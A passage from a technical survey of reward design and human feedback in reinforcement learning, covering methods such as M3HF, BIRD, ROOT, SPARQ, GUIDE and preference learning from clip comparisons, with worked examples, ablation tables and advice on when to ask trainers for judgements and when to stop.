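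M3HF pauses training up to five times. At each pause, a person watches videos of the chefs and comments in ordinary language. A language model identifies the agent each comment is about and turns the comment into a reward term, using a small set of templates for goals such as being close to an object, taking a particular action or bringing an object into a certain state. If the person says that the red chef should fetch the onion, that chef's reward gets a new term equal to minus its distance from the onion.

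Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of the task reward and all the terms so far:

$$\hat{R}(s,a) = \sum_m w_m R_m(s,a)$$

When a new term arrives, M3HF multiplies the weight of every older term $m$ by $\alpha^{M-m}$, where $M$ is the number of the newest term and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a term loses 10% of its weight when the next term arrives and 19% of the remainder when the one after that arrives, before rescaling. After rescaling, M3HF checks whether the agents now earn more task reward. It increases the newest term's weight if they do and reduces it if they don't.

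On one of the harder kitchens, the researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered.

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full M3HF | 102.7 |
| Weights not adjusted to performance | 68.7 |
| Comments turned into rewards without sorting them by agent or using templates | 45.3 |
| A single comment at the start of training | 43.1 |

The last row is direct evidence for revising the reward more than once, because a person who comments only at the start can't respond to the mistakes the chefs make later. But the full version also received more comments, so part of the gain may come from their number rather than their timing.

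Wang and colleagues also tested useless feedback by telling the system at every pause that the chefs had succeeded and had nothing to improve. The agents then did only slightly worse than agents trained with the same algorithm and no comments. But M3HF can detect a bad comment only by checking it against the task reward. If a trainer asked for something the task reward doesn't measure, such as not crowding a colleague at the chopping board, and this slowed the cooking, M3HF would give the request less weight even though it was sensible.

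Gemini 1.5 Pro, a video model, helped very little when it replaced the person. Its feedback was vague, such as advice to improve coordination, whereas the person had pointed out that the chefs were using the wrong vegetable. Researchers have since used newer video models with more success.

### Which choices in the loop matter

Each of these methods adds its own ideas to the loop, and each was tested with different tasks and language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 of these ideas in one system, and compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. For most of the methods, each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight.

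REvolve did best overall, although RDA, which relies on a model's ratings of images from each run, did better on the humanoid robots. The other methods performed similarly. BIRD ran REvolve with the benchmark's own score in place of people's choices, so the result supports REvolve's search method but doesn't show whether its human judges add value.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped:

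- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest under its own reward at any point in training, instead of the last version;
- giving the language model a summary of the results;
- ranking rewards by whether the policy completed the task;
- letting the language model see the last four rounds of the conversation.

More elaborate ideas, such as evolving two separate populations, made no clear difference, nor did starting each new policy from the best earlier one. Many of the researchers' own proposals also failed. They then added five simple choices to RDA and ranked the rewards by benchmark score, and this version came first overall.

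In a separate test with Eureka, the researchers generated a total of 16 rewards, either in a single batch or over several rounds with feedback. The choice made little difference on seven of ten tasks, but the single batch did worst on the other three, which were harder. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms, so a search that started with the wrong terms was unlikely to recover.

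Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to those the benchmark's designers had written. The researchers measured the difference between each reward and the designers' version, ignoring potential-based terms, which don't affect the best policy. Across 40 combinations of method and manipulation task, the difference shrank significantly in only one and grew in ten. The rewards closest to the designers' did not produce better policies either. A revised reward can therefore train a good policy without describing the task well, which is a reason to be careful about reusing it for another robot.

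### Telling the language model what went wrong

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examined rewards that a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote for nine grid worlds and four simulated robots, with no person judging the behaviour. It found two recurring faults. Some rewards gave so much for routine steps that this outweighed the reward for finishing, as with the agent that walked in circles. In others, the model had misread the simulation, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, a bonus was too small to have any effect.

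In their method, the agent trains briefly, and a program checks its reward and success rate for signs of these faults. The language model then receives the diagnosis and rewrites the reward function. This can happen up to three times. The figures below are average success rates over about ten runs.

| What the language model had to work with | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added reward) | 2.3% | 11.7% |
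| One attempt, no feedback | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revision with the trial's numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with the numbers and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with the numbers, the list and a diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the general list, and the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, the researchers also gave the list and a full description of the simulation to a language model that had only one attempt. Revision then had no statistically reliable advantage across three language models and two tasks. Some of the apparent benefit of feedback may therefore come from better instructions at the start.

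Revision did not help in some tasks. In a grid world with lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without any added reward and 54.4% of the time with a revised one. Cardenoso and Caarls likewise found that the average generated reward fails, and they recommend running the whole search several times.

### A video model as the observer

A program that checks numbers can't determine whether a robot moves in the right way. Sadikoglu and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but drags itself along with its front legs, and still earns a high reward for moving forward. Their method, ROOT, uses a video model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to describe how each trained robot's movement differs from what the user asked for.

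ROOT stores every attempt, including the failures, in a tree. Each entry holds the reward program, the policy, the training statistics, the video model's comments and a note on the change's purpose. One language model proposes the next change, a second looks for flaws in the proposal, and a third decides which earlier reward to start from and what to alter. If a revision makes things worse, ROOT can return to an earlier reward and try something else. It trains each policy from scratch, so any improvement comes from the reward and not from habits learned earlier.

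On three unusual gaits, the full method averaged 51.2% on a measure of whether the robot's feet moved in the right pattern. Removing the record of earlier attempts lowered the average to 10.7%, and also removing the video model's comments lowered it to 1.9%. The researchers measured one chosen policy from each search, so luck in the search could account for some of the gap, but the gap was large on all three gaits.

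People took part only at the end, when they compared videos of ROOT's robots with videos from other methods. Excluding ties, they preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the gait. The lower figure is barely above 50%, which would mean no preference.

The study also shows that video models can be wrong. A separate panel of three video models gave one rival method's trot 3.94 out of 5, although the trot scored 0% when measured by its footfalls. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves. A designer who uses a program as the observer should therefore first check that a person could judge the task from the same videos.

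### Slow learning or a wrong reward?

When an agent does badly, the designer has to decide whether to revise the reward or keep training. Revising a good reward too early can make it worse, but more training on a bad reward only makes the agent better at the wrong thing. Plotting the reward next to the agent's behaviour is a good first step in deciding.

| Reward | Behaviour | Likely cause | What to do |
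|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Improving | The agent is still learning | Keep training |
| High or rising | Not improving | The reward favours something else | Revise it |
| Low and flat | Poor | The agent has found nothing to learn from, or the reward is too weak | Score a good run, as described below |

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* turns two of these patterns into rules. The program flags a possible exploit when the average reward in the trial is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, and a possibly weak reward when the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1. These rules give false alarms. In a test with only three runs, switching off the first rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, probably because the rule had been sending good rewards back for revision before the agent had time to learn.

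In the same study, slow learning looked like a faulty reward. A simulated one-legged robot earned an average of 453 with its standard reward after 1,000 episodes, and 472 with a revised one. But the revised version had also used up to 600 episodes in trial runs. When the researchers gave the standard reward the same total of 1,600 episodes, the robot earned 882.

Training several agents on the same reward with different random starting points also helps to show whether failures come from the reward or from the learning. If some agents succeed and others fail, the reward can teach the task but the learning is unreliable. If all fail in the same way, the reward is the more likely cause. On DoorKey, about 96% of the variation in success came from differences between rewards and almost none from chance in training, although so few rewards were tested that the true share could be as low as 66%.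 For the simulated robots, chance in training and other unexplained variation mattered more.

The most direct test is to score a good run and compare it with the score of what the agent is doing. More training can't help if the agent's behaviour scores higher, but if the good run does, the agent has not found it yet. In the corridor, walking straight from A to G scores $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Going to C and then stepping back and forth forever scores 5.74 with no penalty for steps to the left, 3.61 with a penalty of 0.5 and 1.47 with a penalty of 1. An agent that loops under either of the first two rewards is doing what it was trained to do, while one that still loops when the penalty is 1 needs more training.

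The designer needs an example of good behaviour for this test. A person can demonstrate or script one, or an earlier agent may have produced one by luck. CARD, one of the methods in BIRD, automates this check. Before training on a new reward, it tests whether the reward scores stored successful runs above failed ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea to a person's preferences, with a measure of how closely they agree with the ranking a reward implies. If the person's answers don't reflect what they want, the measure could lead the designer to change a reward that was right.

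## Deciding when to ask for judgements and when to stop

Each time the designer revises the reward, somebody has to watch the agent again. ITERS needed about 123 marks to correct one driving habit, and those came from a program, which does not tire as a human trainer would. It is better to treat a human trainer's time as limited, because each judgement takes seconds to watch, decide and respond, and interrupts whatever else the trainer was doing.

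### When the agent should ask

| Rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask at every step | Nothing | Wastes time on behaviour the agent has already learned |
| Ask at random | A chosen rate | Easily misses rare situations that matter |
| Ask when the model is uncertain | An estimate of uncertainty | Misses mistakes the model is confident about |
| Ask when learning stalls | A reliable measure of progress | Misses faults that the measure doesn't capture |

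*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a typical version of the third rule, in which a robot asks when its estimates of the value of its best action vary by more than a set threshold.

Some studies of how often to ask for judgements found that more feedback was better, while others found that too much delayed learning. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested eleven feedback rates on simulated robot arms. The rate set how often a program checked whether the arm's last move had taken it further from its target. If it had, the arm undid the move and tried another. The researchers found both results, at different levels of task difficulty, and the best rate changed during training. They conclude that the rate should change as the agent improves.

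The trainer can also decide when to give a judgement. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared this with having the system ask. In virtual reality, forty-four people sorted crates while a robot carried them back and forth. They gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The system prompted one group after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other group opened the question whenever they liked.

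Prompted people gave more answers (9.2 on average, compared with 5.2) with no measurable extra effort. But 93% of their answers were positive, compared with 78% in the other group, and their answers predicted much less well how safe they later said they had felt. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. The robot did not learn from any of the answers, so the experiment can't show which group's answers would have trained it better.

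### SPARQ: asking when learning stalls

Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SPARQ, which follows the last rule in the table. At each step:

1. The agent chooses an action as usual.
2. SPARQ estimates recent progress, $\Delta J_t$, such as the change in average reward per episode or in the distance to the goal.
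3. It checks whether performance has dropped by more than a threshold ($\Delta J_t < -\epsilon$) or has failed to improve for $P$ steps.
4. If either is true, the agent asks for help, provided that some of the budget is left and it has not asked too recently.
5. The answer replaces the agent's action, the remaining budget falls by one, and the agent has to wait $C$ steps before asking again.
6. The agent learns from the reward

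$$r_t^{\text{eff}} = r_t + \lambda f_t - c\,q_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $f_t$ is the feedback and $\lambda$ is its weight. The last term subtracts a penalty $c$ whenever the agent asks ($q_t = 1$).

Muraleedharan and Anamika suggest setting $P$ to one or two times the length of a typical episode. If episodes last about 10 steps, the agent would ask after 10 to 20 steps without improvement. They set $\epsilon$ low enough that most drops early in training count, then adjust $C$ until the agent asks about as often as the budget allows.

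They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube from a table, with 50,000 steps of training.

| Rule | Final success rate | Share of budget used | Return minus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Ask at every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ and random asking both matched the success of constant asking with about half the feedback. Muraleedharan and Anamika report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, and they attribute the similar final results to the simplicity of the task. The agent was told the cube's position and had to output a position to reach for, so help was useful at almost any time. The published figures also imply a budget of about five requests per episode, while even constant asking used only 1.33, so the test does not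 show how SPARQ performs when requests are tightly limited.

The paper refers to a "human oracle" but describes no participants, so the answers almost certainly came from a program. The reduction is therefore in the number of requests, not in the time a person spends. A few scattered questions might tire a person more than one short session, because each question interrupts other work and requires them to understand what the arm is doing before they answer. The program also supplied the action to take, which is more information than "good" or "bad", so a human trainer might have to give more judgements than the program gave answers.

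SPARQ also relies on a measure of progress that the designer can trust. If the only measure is a learned reward, SPARQ can fail to ask for judgements when they are most needed. In the corridor, the reward rose while the agent stepped back and forth between B and C, and SPARQ would have counted that as progress.

### Which behaviour to ask about

The agent must also choose what to show the trainer. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) describes a method for trainers who label actions good or bad. It considers pairs of possible models, $f$ and $f'$, that nearly agree on every question chosen so far, and picks the action $z$ on which such a pair can differ most:

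$$b(z) = \max_{f, f'} |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

This calculation doesn't depend on the trainer's answers, so the trainer can label the whole batch in one sitting. But some of the questions may concern differences that don't affect what the agent should do. If every plausible model rates a route as bad, the agent gains little by finding out exactly how bad. Lindner, Turchetta and Tschiatschek (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose questions that help distinguish between the policies that might still be best. Their method matched or outperformed earlier ones with significantly fewer questions.

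Simpler rules work well in some tasks and badly in others. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on recorded runs after revealing the true reward in only some of the states. In a world of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, they revealed the reward in half the states. The agent scored 0.7 out of a possible 1 when they chose the states uniformly, but 0.2 when they chose mostly states that the recordings visited often, because the recordings rarely reached the passage. On a path beside a cliff, with the reward revealed in 30% of states, the agent averaged −1,275 when they chose uniformly and −93 when they chose states that the current policy visited often.

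The best selections that Chaudhari and colleagues found included the goal and other states along good routes, states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and, early on, the states that carried penalties. A designer who knows the task can start with these states.

### Trainers of differing reliability

With several trainers, the algorithm also has to estimate how reliable each one is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* extends Advise, which has a single trainer and must be told how often that trainer is right. The extended version uses all the trainers' judgements to estimate which actions are right, then estimates each trainer's reliability from how well their judgements agree with those estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

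The researchers simulated four trainers who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Suppose an action is as likely to be right as wrong, the most reliable trainer calls it bad and the other three call it good. A majority vote would approve it. If the trainers make their mistakes independently, the odds that it is right are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.29$$

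which is a probability of 0.22. The trainer who is usually wrong is still useful, because their praise counts as evidence against an action.

After each episode, a person is asked to judge the actions with the highest uncertainty scores. The method combines the judgements with what the agent has learned from the task reward to calculate the probability that each action is the best available. The uncertainty score is highest when this probability equals that of a blind guess. With four actions, a probability of 0.25 scores 1 and 0.9 scores 0.22.

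The method worked best in tasks with few good solutions. In one, an agent controlled insulin doses for three simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The figures show the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Random questions | Most uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
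| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having any feedback, and choosing which questions to ask added 5 to 8 percentage points. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing the questions made almost no difference, perhaps because the agent was often uncertain between equally good actions.

The experiments used only simulated trainers, whose reliability never changed. The method also assumes that the right action stays the same, so it could wrongly rate a trainer who has raised their standards as unreliable. It sends every question to all the trainers, so the total time people spend answering grows with the number of trainers.

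### GUIDE and its stand-in for the trainer

GUIDE collects feedback continuously for ten minutes, then replaces the human trainer with a network trained on the ratings. Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, with one run in five held out to check that the network isn't memorising them.

In the user study, Zhang and colleagues paid 50 adults 20 dollars each and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing. GUIDE builds on the algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG trained on the task reward alone. The 30% figure probably refers to the 15 trainers with the best test scores, since the researchers mention only a "large margin" for all 50. GUIDE also reached DDPG's level in half the training time. In *Bowling*, it was only slightly ahead.

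Part of the gain seems to come from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, agents trained with GUIDE were uncovering the maze faster than those trained with DDPG, although the gap closed later. It is less clear how much the stand-in helped. Zhang and colleagues checked its predictions for new runs, but they report no comparison with agents that received the same ten minutes of feedback and then continued on the task reward alone.

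A reward model that stands in for a person's judgements becomes less reliable as the agent moves away from the behaviour the person judged. As a remedy, *CueLearner* (2025) describes collecting new feedback on the changed behaviour and retraining the model.

The other weakness is that the stand-in's scoring stays fixed after the trainer leaves, although Ji and Chen found signs that GUIDE's trainers had been changing their standards. Suppose a trainer rates wandering at +0.6 in the first five minutes and −0.2 in the next five. If the agent wanders equally often in both halves, the stand-in will learn to predict about +0.2. It will then keep rewarding behaviour that the trainer had already begun to punish and might by now punish more heavily.

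In the maze games, the task reward limits the damage from outdated praise. It subtracts 1 at every step, and a rating can add at most 1, so a loop can never earn a positive total. In a task without such a penalty, outdated praise could make a loop's total positive while the trainer is away. It would be safer for the trainer to return occasionally, rate some new behaviour, and compare those ratings with the stand-in's.

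### What the trainer sees

Showing trainers how the agent is doing might encourage them to train it better. Li, Whiteson and colleagues tested this in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015). Over the internet, 51 people trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris, as often as they liked for seven days. One group saw only the game. The second also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and the third also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move. Uncertainty meant the distance between the current board and the three most similar boards that the trainer had judged.

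| | Performance shown | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, relative to game only | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Amount of feedback, relative to game only | 1.7 times | 3.9 times |
| Lines cleared per game after training (game only: 926.5) | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to train for longer and give more feedback, but the group that gave the most feedback trained the worst agents. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the study provides only weak evidence about how well people trained their agents, though its evidence about how much they trained is good.

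Li and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty chart distracted people, because any judgement made the bars shorter, whether or not it was correct. To test this, they took the feedback from the group that saw only the game and added random judgements to some of the unjudged moves. When they did this for a quarter of those moves, the resulting agents performed about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. The algorithm can use uncertainty to choose its questions, but a trainer who sees it may treat it as a score and try to improve it.

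*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result. An agent was designed to choose worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. Trainers gave it more feedback, but it performed worse than an agent that always chose the best move it could.

### When to stop

In principle, the agent should stop asking when even its best question costs more than the answer is worth. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proves this for a robot that learns from comparisons and chooses the question $Q$ with the highest value of

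$$I(Q) - c(Q)$$

where $I$ is the information it expects from the answer and $c$ is the cost of asking. The robot stops when this value is negative for every question.

The same idea works for good-or-bad judgements. Suppose a trainer is right 80% of the time and an action is equally likely to be good or bad. The first judgement is expected to give 0.28 bits of information, where one bit would settle the matter. If the answer is "good", a second judgement is expected to give 0.18 bits, and if that is also "good", a third is expected to give only 0.07. If a judgement is worth requesting only when it is expected to give more than 0.1 bits, the agent should stop after two "good" answers.

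*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that the rule stopped close to the best moment in four simulated tasks. However, the users were simulated too, and the researchers had used such users to tune the penalty for asking. With a real person, the designer has to guess how many bits of information justify a minute of that person's time. The calculation also assumes that old answers remain true, which they may not if the trainer's standards are rising.

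In practice, several signs suggest that it is time to stop:

- The agent's results in test runs have levelled off, although the trainer is still giving feedback. In the Tetris study, most of the improvement came in the first 400 or so moves, but some people carried on for thousands more.
- The model correctly predicts the trainer's new judgements before they give them, including judgements of recent behaviour.
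- The success rate has stayed above a target for a set period. Muraleedharan and Anamika recommend this check for SPARQ, which otherwise goes on asking occasionally after the agent has learned the task.

If results level off while the agent is still doing badly, more judgements of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the trainer's time is better spent revising the reward. If the trainer gives different answers when shown the same clip twice within a few minutes, they probably need a break. Silence alone is an unreliable sign, since Cobot's users went quiet both when they were satisfied and when bored.

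Trainers may also find it hard to tell whether their last round of feedback improved the agent, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to this problem. A simple test is to run the versions from before and after that round from the same starting points, and ask the trainer which is better without telling them which is newer. If they can't tell, or prefer the older one, another round of the same feedback is probably not worth their time.

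## Choosing between judgements and comparisons

A trainer who says which of two versions of an agent is better is giving a preference comparison instead of a judgement. An agent can also learn from comparisons throughout its training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this works even for agents that need far more practice than a person could watch. The approach later became widely known for its role in training large language models.

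### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

The method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent practises with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's predictions as its reward.
2. The system cuts clips of one or two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or answers "can't tell".
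3. The reward model learns from the answers so far, which changes the agent's reward.

The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each step, but the person judges whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, which Pref-GUIDE also uses to predict how likely a person is to prefer clip A to clip B:

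$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

Chess ratings use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The probability of preferring A is then $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.731$. The loss for an answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. If the person prefers A, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.313$. If they prefer B, it is $-\ln 0.269 \approx 1.313$. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, and in this example the gradient with respect to the two reward totals is about 2.7 times as large for the unexpected answer as for the expected one. An answer of "equal" counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards answers of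 "can't tell".

People sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the choice is, so Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip by mistake, this assumption reduces the loss from about 10 to about 3, and the model hardly changes instead of changing a lot to fit one error.

### What comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step therefore does not change the predicted answers if the clips are the same length, but it can change what the agent does.

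In the corridor, suppose one reward model gives +1 for a step right and −1 for a step left, and another gives +2 and 0. Both fit any set of comparisons between clips of equal length equally well, so collecting more of these comparisons would not distinguish them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent at C that uses the first model earns 1 by finishing and 0.71 by turning back once and then finishing, so it finishes. With the second model it earns 2 by finishing and $0 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42$ by turning back once and then finishing, so it turns back, having found a positive circuit.

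Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as ending a run when a robot falls over. They did so because such endings reveal something about the task, but the change also means that adding a constant to the reward at every step no longer affects which policy is best, just as when the frog is returned to the start of its maze.

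### Labels, hours and results

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, and on seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Contractors made most of the comparisons, using a short description of the task and spending 3 to 5 seconds on each pair. Each task took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time.

An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours at the clips' rate of 15 steps per second. The 5,500 pairs contain about 5 hours of play, so the trainers saw roughly 0.6% of what the agent did. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about 36 dollars, while the computing cost about 25 dollars.

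On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that learned from the task reward. The Atari results were mixed. When a program answered according to the game score, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in *BeamRider* and *Pong*, but not in *Breakout* or *Space Invaders*. Human answers were usually about as useful as the program's or slightly less so. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

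People did better than the program in two cases. In the driving game *Enduro*, they favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped an agent that rarely overtook by chance. For a four-legged robot, the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this hint helped. However, each result with human answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks.

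Three other behaviours had no existing reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800, each in under an hour of human time. In *Enduro*, the agent used about 1,300 comparisons to learn to stay level with other cars. The researchers were the trainers in all three cases and judged the results by watching them.

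### Asking throughout training

People give more feedback early in training than later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of behaviour from an agent that had not yet learned anything. After that, the rate of comparisons fell gradually, halving over the first 2 million steps.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the later questions mattered by training some agents with comparisons collected only at the start. These agents did worse than those trained with comparisons collected throughout. In *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and their rallies repeated the same sequence of shots forever. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, because its examples came from early in training, when the agent played very differently. A program gave the answers in this test (700 per robot task and about 5,000 per game), so the failure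 can't be due to tired or inconsistent trainers.

Choosing carefully which clips to compare mattered less than the length of the clips. The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. On the robot tasks, the researchers would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results from single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per second of video, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could judge without spending much extra time working out what was happening.

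### Compared with TAMER and COACH

TAMER predicts the trainer's judgement of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, while COACH uses each judgement to change the policy directly. The table compares them with learning from preference comparisons.

| | TAMER | COACH | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer judges | Recent actions | Recent actions, relative to the agent's usual behaviour | Two short clips, relative to each other |
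| When | While the agent acts | While the agent acts | Later, from recordings |
| Information per answer | Good or bad, and how strongly if the trainer presses repeatedly | Whether to do more or less of something, and by how much | Which clip is better |
| Simulator | Not needed | Not needed | Needed in practice |
| Agent experience | Three games of *Tetris*, or 15 minutes of *Bowling* with Deep TAMER | Less than two minutes per behaviour on a robot | 50 million steps per Atari game |
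| Rising standards | New judgements gradually replace old ones, but fainter praise can undo good behaviour | Copes well if judgements follow the agent's progress | Copes well if the trainer still ranks behaviour in the same order |

These figures come from separate experiments on different tasks, and Christiano and colleagues did not run TAMER or COACH on their own tasks. They argue that COACH would take too much human time on Atari games because it learns only while a person is giving feedback. They describe TAMER as closer to their own method, since it also learns a reward function, but note that it was used on much simpler tasks.

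The agent needs so much practice that it has to train in a simulator. A physical robot would have to run non-stop for almost 39 days to collect 926 hours of experience, and it would spend much of that time falling over. Someone with a real robot and only an afternoon is better off judging it live.

Comparisons still work when the trainer's standards rise, because the trainer applies the same standard to both clips. At the junction with routes of 10, 6 and 4 steps, a trainer who judges one route at a time may praise the 6-step route at first and punish it once the agent improves. A trainer who compares routes will prefer 6 steps to 10 early on and 4 steps to 6 later. These answers are consistent, and together they rank the three routes correctly.

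Comparisons don't help if the trainer changes their mind about which behaviour is better. If someone first wants a robot to be fast and later wants it to be quiet, their old answers contradict the new ones. In the Atari experiments, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 answers. This limit was meant to keep up with the agent's changing behaviour, but it would also gradually remove outdated preferences.

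### Whether people compare better than they score

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they report no measurements of this. They did test how well a model could learn from each, using answers from a program instead of people. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The program made no mistakes in its comparisons or its scores, so this test doesn't measure how consistent people are at either.

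Scores can contain less information than comparisons, even though anyone can sort a list of scores to find out which item is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that scores must contain at least as much information only if people make the same kinds of error when scoring and comparing, and reports experiments showing that they don't. For example, suppose clip A deserves one point more than clip B, and a trainer's scores vary around the right value with a standard deviation of one point. Sorting the scores puts the clips in the wrong order 24% of the time. Someone who sees the clips together may be wrong much less often, because a harsh mood affects both clips equally.

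*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found in experiments on a variety of tasks that individual scores were often significantly noisier than individual comparisons. Comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their noise was low enough. The paper is not about training agents, where speed also matters because a comparison requires the trainer to watch two clips.

### Rating one clip at a time

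*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ratings and comparisons with the same people. In its rating method, the trainer watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The trainer can therefore say that every clip so far is bad, whereas someone comparing two bad clips can only call one better or both equal.

The method adds up the predicted rewards for a clip and rescales the total to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1. It then divides this range into one interval per class, and sets the boundaries so that each interval contains as many clips as the trainer put in that class. The predicted probability that the trainer chooses class $i$, whose interval runs from $B_i$ to $B_{i+1}$, is

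$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - B_i)(\tilde R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - B_j)(\tilde R - B_{j+1})}}$$

where $k$ reflects how consistent the trainer is. With two classes, a boundary at 0.5 and $k = 10$, a clip with $\tilde R = 0.8$ has a 95% chance of being called "good". If the trainer calls it "bad", training lowers the predicted rewards for its steps.

Twenty people with no experience of the tasks took part. Seven trained a simulated cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings with only two classes and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order.

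On average, participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. For the cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. Participants found ratings less demanding and less discouraging, and felt they had done the task better with them, but they liked the two methods equally.

On the cheetah and swimmer tasks, agents trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons, or better. White and colleagues also report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three best trainers on each task, but this is weak evidence because those trainers were selected by their results. Both methods produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the one learned from ratings looked better.

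The study gave both methods equal time, which is a fair test if the trainer's time is the main constraint. It does not show that a rating is more informative than a comparison. With two classes, either can give at most one bit, so the advantage has to come mainly from speed or the kind of information. If ratings are right 80% of the time and each answer is equally likely beforehand, 14.03 ratings per minute give about 3.9 bits. At 8.7 per minute, comparisons would have to be right about 87% of the time to give as much. Ratings can therefore be the better use of half an hour even if they are noisier than comparisons.

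The difference in speed may also depend on practice. White and colleagues' participants took about 7 seconds per comparison, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who each judged hundreds or thousands of pairs, took 3 to 5 seconds.

### How many classes

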